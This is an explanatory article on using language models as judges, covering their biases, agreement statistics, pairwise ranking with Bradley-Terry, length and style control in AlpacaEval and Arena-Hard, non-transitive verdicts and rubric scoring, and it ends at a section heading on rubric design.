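# Language models as judges: pairwise comparison, rubrics, trained evaluators and the evidence for their reliability

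## What a model judge is and how its reliability is measured

A model judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of language models. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge receives a question, one or more answers and an instruction about what to look for, and returns a score, a label or a preference, often with a short explanation. Testing the judge itself is called meta-evaluation. Researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct. Gold labels usually come from people and sometimes from a program.

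AI safety work relies on model judges when the behaviour being studied appears only in long, free-form conversations. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, for example, an investigator model plays users and tools in invented scenarios to probe the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests), reports 2,300 sessions per model and roughly 30 scored dimensions. Anthropic relies on a judge's scores when, in a later card, it calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, and when it reports a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in the card for Mythos 5.1.

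### Why open-ended answers need a judge

When a question has one short answer, a program can check it by exact match. For longer answers, evaluators traditionally used overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text. If the reference is "the treaty failed because neither side could verify compliance", the answer "it collapsed since inspections were impossible" is roughly right but shares almost no words with it. An answer that copies the reference but changes "neither" to "either" has nearly perfect overlap, even though the change reverses the meaning.

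How much better a model judge does than word-overlap metrics depends on the task. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, scored 450 model responses to programming tasks by hand and compared their scores with those of automatic methods. On translating code between languages, the best judge reached a correlation of 81.32 (out of 100) with the human scores, against 34.23 for ChrF++, a leading overlap metric. On generating code from a description, the gap was much smaller, at 68.51 against 64.92. Overlap metrics also do well when most answers are names. On the local-knowledge questions of *CUS-QA* (2025), BLEU and ROUGE correlated above 0.85 with human verdicts when comparing whole systems. But even for short answers, *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) gives evidence that exact match and word-level F1 understate how often models answer correctly,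 and that the judge's higher scores do not come from accepting wrong answers.

People can grade open-ended answers, but paying them gets expensive. For the MT-Bench study described below, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their graders, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 questions. At that rate, comparing every pair of 20 models on 80 questions would cost $15,200, with only one person judging each comparison. Adding a 21st model would cost another $1,600.

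### Asking for a score from 1 to 10

The simplest model judge needs only one prompt. Zheng and colleagues published a version that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, give a brief explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10, but it doesn't define the difference between, for example, a 6 and a 7.

Model judges' scores tend to cluster in a narrow range. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, scoring every response ten times. On a 10-point scale, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. On a 5-point scale, Llama 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in about 42.5%.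 Scores also varied between runs. Even the most consistent judges gave a response their own most frequent score for it only 70–80% of the time. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, would remove most of this variation but would not spread the scores out.

Judges differ in where on the scale their scores cluster. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided the extremes and clustered their scores in the middle. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 cross-graded Thai bar exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analysis, but its scores were in effect pass/fail.

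A judge's scores also depend on the numerical range it is told to use. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge, answers and criteria constant, changed only the range, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale. Compared with a 0-to-5 range, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points. Some of the ranges were unusual, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but switching from 0-to-5 to an ordinary 0-to-10 range was enough to lower the average on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 97.4 to 93.3. With a range of 6 to 7, 16.0% of scores differed from the 0-to-5 baseline by more than 10 points, and moving the range slightly, to 6.2 to 7.2, raised that to 81.5%. A likely reason is that the judge still writes "7" for an excellent answer when the maximum is 7.2, and that converts to only 80.

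Such scores can still help compare models. If the judge, prompt and scale stay the same, a higher average can point to a better model. An "8" on its own carries little information, so evaluators who want more informative scores usually write a rubric, a set of explicit criteria for the judge to apply.

### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-guided judging

The 1-to-10 prompt is an example of pointwise scoring, in which the judge receives one answer and gives it a score or label. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scores to miss subtle differences and to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is harder to scale, however, because n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

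Reference-guided judging adds a correct or model answer to the prompt, and it can be used with either format. It helps with simple mathematics, where GPT-4 sometimes endorsed a wrong answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answer it was judging misled it. In a test on 10 mathematics questions, each judged with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call and adding that solution to the judging prompt as a reference cut them to 3.

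### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues gave the field its vocabulary and its most quoted number, the rate at which GPT-4 agrees with human graders. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics, and collected answers from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude. 58 human graders cast around 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged all the pairs. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed 81% of the time.

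That comparison supports the claim that GPT-4 was about as good as another person, but it leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, where random voting would give 33%. A judge can also agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other. If three graders vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three graders. Zheng and colleagues point this out, and treat the agreement between single graders and the human majority as the real ceiling. That ceiling was 90% without ties, fairly close to GPT-4's 85%, and 81% with them, well above its 66%. Agreement also rose from 70% for closely matched models, where people most want a judge, to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs.

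The same study named the biases that later work keeps measuring.

**Position bias** is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of similar quality, then showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1 kept its verdict in 23.8% and favoured whichever answer came first in 75.0%. Newer judges vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on the MT-Bench votes, again in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from an even split by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2.

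**Length bias**, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a rephrased copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). But they used ordinary answers and a single prompt, so their result does not show that a current judge would be unaffected by deliberate padding.

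**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, more favourably than they deserve. The 2023 evidence for it was weak. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues declined to conclude that the bias existed.

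### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the gold label. It can be high even when the judge doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. For example, if people accept 80 of 100 answers and the judge accepts all 100, raw agreement is 80%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

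Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall rates of accepting and rejecting but assigned verdicts at random. In the example, the probability that both accept by chance is 0.80 × 1.00, and the probability that both reject by chance is 0.20 × 0, so p_e is 0.80. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), which is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

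Balanced accuracy leads to a similar conclusion through a different calculation. It averages the share of good answers that the judge accepts and the share of bad answers that it rejects, so a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad scores 0.50. The table compares the judge that accepts everything with one that can tell them apart.

| | Accepts everything | Makes distinctions |
|---|---|---|
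| Good answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Bad answers rejected | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Four points of raw agreement separate a useless judge from a moderately useful one.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of labels. Suppose only 5% of answers are bad, and the second judge still accepts good answers and rejects bad ones at the same rates. Raw agreement rises to 88.5%, kappa drops to 0.29, and balanced accuracy stays at 0.75. Safety data are often this lopsided because most responses are harmless, and researchers disagree about what to do. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which studies replies to users showing signs of psychosis, uses kappa because the labels are lopsided and reports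 values of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason and relies on raw agreement and two substitutes. One of these, PABAK, is twice the raw agreement minus one when there are two labels, and would be 0.60 for the judge that accepts everything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly reports both raw agreement and chance-corrected figures.

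Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa need careful reading. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and they attribute this to chance. They say that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, but with their own chance level of one third, it gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw figure excludes items that people judged to be ties, while their kappa appears to include them. The choice of gold label matters just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

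For scores and rankings, researchers use rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of items matches people's. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two orderings rank alike minus the share they rank oppositely, so it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. A judge that scores everything two points too high can still have a perfect rank correlation. That error doesn't affect a leaderboard, but it lets through answers that should miss a pass mark. Correlation also depends on whether the items are whole systems or single answers. In *CUS-QA*, a Llama 3.3 70B judge correlated with people above 0.95 in most conditions for systems and at around 0.6–0.8 for single answers, since errors on individual answers partly cancel in an average.

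### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when given the same input again, and valid if it judges what it is meant to judge. A judge can be reliable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a test-retest score of 0.992, but it had a strong position bias and picked the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time.

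Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits altered only the wording and should have left the verdict unchanged. Others altered the substance, for instance by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins, and should have changed the verdict. Human annotators decided which way each substantive edit should move it. Across seven judges, the verdict stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the substantive ones, so these judges would have passed a test of consistency alone. The second figure is low partly because the researchers converted graded scores into verdicts at a cut-off that kept each judge steady at least 90% of the time. It also concerns a single, rather subtle criterion.

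Agreement with human labels is a better test of validity, but it is not conclusive either. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the surface form of the two answers, not their meaning. It matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match about half. A judge could therefore get much of its agreement score on MT-Bench from surface form.

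## Pairwise comparison: choosing the better of two answers

A judge that scores answers out of 10 needs a stable idea of what each score means, and the clustered, shifting scores in the previous section suggest that many model judges lack one. Pairwise comparison removes the need for a scale, and a statistical model can turn many pairwise verdicts into a ranking.

### The case for comparison

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory of pairwise comparison in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. If two objects are close in quality, these fluctuations often reverse their order, so people pick the better one only a little more than half the time, whereas they almost always pick it if the objects are far apart. The share of votes each object gets therefore shows how far apart they are,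 without anyone scoring either one. Thurstone meant the law to cover physical quantities and "excellence of specimens in an educational scale".

The resulting unit has no physical meaning. Thurstone later called it "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but noted that the method allows formal checks of internal consistency. For example, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Model judges sometimes fail this check, as the experiments on non-transitivity below show.

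Researchers in education later used comparison to grade essays and other complex work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) reviews this literature and reports that comparison beat rubric scoring in its own legal tasks. People tell two things apart more reliably than they place one thing on a scale, and they find it less tiring. Comparison also captures qualities such as persuasiveness or analytical depth, which experts recognise but struggle to list in advance. It also reduces the effect of differences in severity, because an examiner who marks every essay harshly can still choose the better of two. Comparison should help in the same way with a model judge that gives almost every answer an 8.

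Comparison also has drawbacks. Yang and colleagues note that a ranking built from preferences is harder to audit than a list of criteria, because it doesn't record why one answer won. Stable results also require many comparisons per item, according to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*.

Only some model judges share the human advantage in pairwise comparison. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested several judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a known better answer. GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it picked a winner and 88.0% when it scored the answers separately. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, reaching 79.3%, compared with 74.2% when it picked a winner. The researchers' explanation is that a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of two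 answers at once.

The best recent evidence for pairwise comparison comes from ranking whole models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with known correct answers and made the multiple-choice questions open-ended. A judge, gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of answers without access to the correct answer. On four of the five benchmarks, the resulting ranking of models had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with their ranking by accuracy.

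The fifth benchmark was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the judge answered correctly only 4.9% of the time. Comparing answers in pairs put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, versus 38.2% when the same judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Comparison did better with three of the four weak judges tested. With a strong judge, OpenAI's o3, the two methods performed about equally well, so comparison is mainly useful in case the judge is weaker than its user thinks.

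The two studies measure different things, so these results do not necessarily conflict with the Llama result. Wang and colleagues counted individual verdicts, while Remeli and Hardt ranked models over hundreds of questions, where errors on individual pairs partly cancel out. Their judge also lacked specific facts, which is a different weakness from struggling to compare two texts.

A judge that doesn't know the answers can still rank models by accuracy, partly because less accurate models also tend to have bad habits that the judge marks down. In almost 58% of the answer pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. The judge's choices on these pairs alone still put 84% of model pairs in the right order. One reason was that less accurate models more often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves, which Remeli and Hardt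 call echo. When they added echo to the first of two answers that were both right or both wrong, the judge's preference for that answer fell from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was correct, adding echo made no clear difference. A developer could train this habit away without making the model more accurate, and Remeli and Hardt didn't test whether the comparison could be gamed this way.

### Running a comparison

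The judge's prompt contains the task, the two answers under neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and a question. The question's wording determines what the ranking measures. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge which answer it was more confident was correct, whereas the question in a general chat benchmark is which response is better overall.

Many prompts also tell the judge to reason before giving its verdict. This helps small judges a lot but does not always help strong ones. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% accuracy on MT-Bench when it had to pick a winner without reasoning first. GPT-4o improved slightly on RewardBench without reasoning, from 88.6% to 90.5%.

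Because of position bias, careful evaluators have each pair judged twice, with the answers swapped the second time. An alternative that needs half as many judgements is to have each pair judged once, in random order. Over many tasks the bias then favours each model about equally often, but it still adds noise to every verdict.

Suppose the judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first. The simplest rule, which the MT-Bench study used, is to record a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This is cautious, but it ignores how strongly the judge preferred each answer. If the judge gave A a 90% probability of being better when A came first and 40% when A came second, the average is 65%, a mild preference for A. Wang and colleagues found that using the average of the judge's probabilities was more accurate than using its single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 tests, which covered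 both pairwise and pointwise judging. The method requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

Averaging over both orders doesn't make a judge useful if it mostly responds to position. When the judge gives whichever answer comes first a 95% chance of winning, each answer averages 50%, and the result doesn't show which is better.

A prompt can let the judge declare a tie or force it to choose. Allowing ties seems more accurate when two answers are equally good, and it keeps trivial differences in style from deciding the result. But a judge can also declare a tie because the comparison is hard. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that offering ties increased position bias and made the verdicts less consistent with one another. Forced choices also contain some information, as the pairs with two correct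 answers showed. A reasonable compromise is to present the answers in both orders, force a choice each time, and count the result as a tie if the two choices disagree.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The usual way to turn verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model i a strength θ_i and assumes that the probability of winning depends only on the difference in strength:

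$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Rearranging gives the log-odds of a win, where p is the probability that i beats j:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

If model A beats model B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.10. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, uses the same curve with a different unit. The gap in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, or about 191 in this example.

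| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

Gaps in strength add up, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should be 2.20 ahead of C and beat it 90% of the time. Real verdicts rarely fit this exactly. Suppose the judge compares each pair 100 times, and A beats C only 80 times. No set of strengths reproduces all three results, so the method chooses the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, an approach called maximum likelihood. Here it puts A 0.86 ahead of B and B 0.86 ahead of C, which gives fitted win rates of 70% for each neighbouring pair and 85% for A against C. Because each model's rating depends on all the others, the Elo gap between A and B falls from 191 points to 149, although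 the verdicts between those two models haven't changed.

Many leaderboards call their scores "Elo" even when they calculate them with Bradley-Terry. The original Elo system updates ratings after every game. A player with a 75% chance of winning gains a quarter of some constant K for a win and loses three quarters of K for a loss. The final ratings depend on the order of the games and on the choice of K. Updating after every game suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed set of answers doesn't change between comparisons. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings depended heavily on such settings. Bradley-Terry has no such settings for the user to choose, and the article considers it a good option for large datasets with a similar number of comparisons for each model. Remeli and Hardt compared Bradley-Terry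 with Elo, plain win rates and another rating system, TrueSkill, and found that Bradley-Terry tracked accuracy best on average.

Ratings are relative, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, and the top-ranked model may still fail most of the tasks. Equal win rates also don't always mean equal gaps in quality. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example in which B beats A and C beats B, each in 71% of judgements, yet one gap is 50% larger than the other because impressions of some specimens vary more than impressions of others. The Bradley-Terry model assumes there are no such differences in variability.

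### One baseline or every pair

Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per task, a number that grows quickly as models are added. For 20 models and the 805 tasks of the AlpacaEval benchmark, that is 190 pairs per task and 152,950 comparisons in total, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. Using one of the 20 models as a fixed baseline and comparing the others only with it takes 15,295 comparisons, a tenth as many. Adding a new model then takes one comparison per task instead of 20.

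An evaluator can also compare a random sample of the pairs, since Bradley-Terry doesn't need a comparison for every pair. On two of their benchmarks, Remeli and Hardt collected only 20–30% of the possible comparisons, and their rankings matched the accuracy ranking about as well as on the benchmarks where they collected all of them. The best-known benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 still compared models against a baseline.

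### AlpacaEval and the removal of length

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the baseline answers and acted as the judge. For each of the 805 instructions, the judge received the baseline answer and the tested model's answer in random order and gave a probability that the tested model's answer was better. The tested model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

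Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that longer answers won too easily. They changed only the instructions on length given to GPT-4 Turbo, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. To estimate it, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with three terms:

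$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \cdot \tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{length}}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry gap between the tested model m and the baseline b. The second depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so the second 1,000 extra words count for less than the first 1,000. The third term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate from the other two.

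For example, without the instruction term, a wordy model with a model term of 0.1 and an average length term of 0.5 has a raw win rate of logistic(0.6), or about 65%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to logistic(0.1), or about 52%.

On the real data, the range for GPT-4 Turbo narrowed from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The ranking's Spearman correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models in common, this improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Proprietary models, whose answers tended to be shorter, mostly moved up the ranking, and several open models dropped eight places.

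Developers could game the correction too, by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters so that the regression would attribute the losses to their length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small, which reduced the gain but still left the win rate at 12.2%.

Other researchers doubted the estimates for ordinary models too. The regression can separate length from quality only if a model produces some long answers and some short ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval never checks this. If every answer from a model is much longer than the baseline's, the data don't show how the model does at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate.

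*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared length-controlled win rates with human votes. When GPT-4 gave concise answers, people preferred them to the baseline's 10.81% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 35.16%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because people voted on answers of unequal length and the correction estimates the result at equal length. When people instead compared the concise answers with baseline answers of similar length, the concise answers won 29.56% of the time, so the length-controlled rate was about 6 points too high. For answers that GPT-4 wrote under a prompt asking for higher quality, it was about 10 points too low (49.37% against 58.88%). Length control made AlpacaEval much harder to game by padding, but the corrected win rate was only a rough estimate.

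### Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval's instructions were also fairly simple, and easy prompts don't separate strong models. For Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected harder ones automatically. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, and grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities:

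- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

Each prompt got one point for each quality it had. Li and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that averaged below 5. This removed topics such as "Flirty Texting Strategies" and kept others such as game development and mathematical proofs. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics, for a total of 500.

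The baseline was GPT-4-0314, a strong model at the time. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, first wrote its own solution and then rated the two answers against each other on a 5-point scale, so that a clear loss counted for more than a narrow one. It judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgements per model at a cost of about $20. The harder prompts separated models better. The 95% confidence intervals of two models' scores did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench.

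Li and colleagues also extended length control to style by adding the number of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry model. Without style control, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the ordinary version's 41.7. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 93.2% to 98.6% when the researchers applied style control to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes.

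A fixed baseline becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose one new model beats the old baseline 95% of the time and another beats it 97% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry curve they are about 92 Elo points apart, and the better one should win 63% of direct comparisons. On 500 prompts, the difference between 95% and 97% is barely distinguishable from chance, while a 63% win rate in a direct comparison is easy to detect. The maintainers replaced the prompts and judges in a second version, but the replacement judges are now old too. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, this version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

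### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ranking models against a baseline assumes that verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If they aren't, a model's rank depends on the choice of baseline. Verdicts can fail to be transitive if the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for thoroughness, and C to A for clarity, so no ranking fits all three verdicts.

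Xu and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdicts form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They used AlpacaEval with 20 models and two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. They then counted the instructions that produced a cycle among groups of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, cycles appeared on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles appeared on 21–23% of instructions whatever the models. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly better than chance.

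Position bias caused much of the problem. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on over 96% of instructions. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging both orders instead of one random order cut the number of cycles by 17–44%. Position bias wasn't the only cause, though, because GPT-4 Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where none of its verdicts depended on order. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

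After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat each other in a circle, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Such differences can reorder models of similar strength. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. Some of this movement would probably occur even with a perfectly transitive judge, since sampling noise also makes closely matched models swap places.

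Their remedy was a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and Bradley-Terry combines the results. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 85.4% without length control and from 95.0% to 96.4% with it. Controlling for length raised the correlation far more than the tournament did. Bradley-Terry doesn't remove the inconsistency, because it gives each model a single score and so averages over cycles. The ranking can still change when models are added or removed.

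To reduce the number of matches, Xu and colleagues proposed a tournament called Swim (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). As in a Swiss-system chess tournament, Swim pairs a new model with opponents near its current estimated strength and updates the estimate after each match. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 matches instead of about 20, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

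Pointwise scoring can't produce cycles because each answer gets a single score, but the scores tend to tie or cluster. Xu and colleagues tested only two judges, both now several generations old, and found far fewer cycles with the stronger one. How often the best current judges produce cycles is an open question.

### Tournaments in current use

Newer benchmarks have adopted the tournament and reduced the number of comparisons by choosing pairs selectively. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, tests models on practical work from 44 occupations, where the answer is a set of files such as a report or a spreadsheet. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, as of late November 2026, describes the procedure. One of three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) compares two anonymous submissions for the same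 task, presented in random order. Each model first meets a balanced mix of opponents. Once rough ratings exist, the system favours pairs of models with similar ratings, because a match with a predictable winner adds little information. A Bradley-Terry model then produces the ratings, with a tie counting as half a win for each side and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

Choosing opponents this way can inflate the standard reliability statistic. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* warns of this problem with some adaptive methods of choosing pairs in education. Artificial Analysis doesn't report that statistic and instead publishes confidence intervals, using a method that relies less on the Bradley-Terry assumptions being exactly right.

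Artificial Analysis uses pairwise comparison in only one of the nine evaluations in its main index. This evaluation, AA-Briefcase, consists of long office projects and carries 15% of the index's weight. Its judges compare submissions on depth of analysis and how professional the presentation looks, and they may declare a tie. For requirements with a clear pass or fail, they grade each submission against a rubric, and the firm converts those grades into artificial head-to-head matches so that both kinds of result fit on one Elo scale.

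## Rubrics: scoring against written criteria

A judge using a rubric gives a verdict on each written criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. This can show why one answer beat another and whether the winner is good enough to use, neither of which is recorded in a pairwise ranking.

### The case for rubrics

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. They sent Google about 3,600 health questions, and GPT-4.1 checked the summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. They did much better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), so their main weakness was omission. Where physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to watch for, 22.2% of the summaries made it.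 A single mark of 4 out of 10 would not have distinguished omissions from false or harmful claims, which a developer would probably fix in different ways.

Written criteria also let other people dispute specific scoring decisions. One of the physicians' criteria awards 7 points if the answer "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Another doctor could object that 7 is too many, or that the statement is irrelevant to the question. Evaluators can also audit the judge one criterion at a time, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Autorubric*. They can compare its verdicts with human ones, then rewrite or drop the criteria on which it is unreliable.

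The judge also needs less expertise, because a physician has already decided what a good answer contains. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular warning sign is easier than deciding whether the answer is good medicine.

These advantages depend on the criteria being specific. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose policy allows 30 days for returning electronics. If the rubric asks only for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day limit. Roy and colleagues argue that the same model with two different rubrics is in effect two different judges, so evaluators should test the model and rubric together.

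### Choices in designing a rubric

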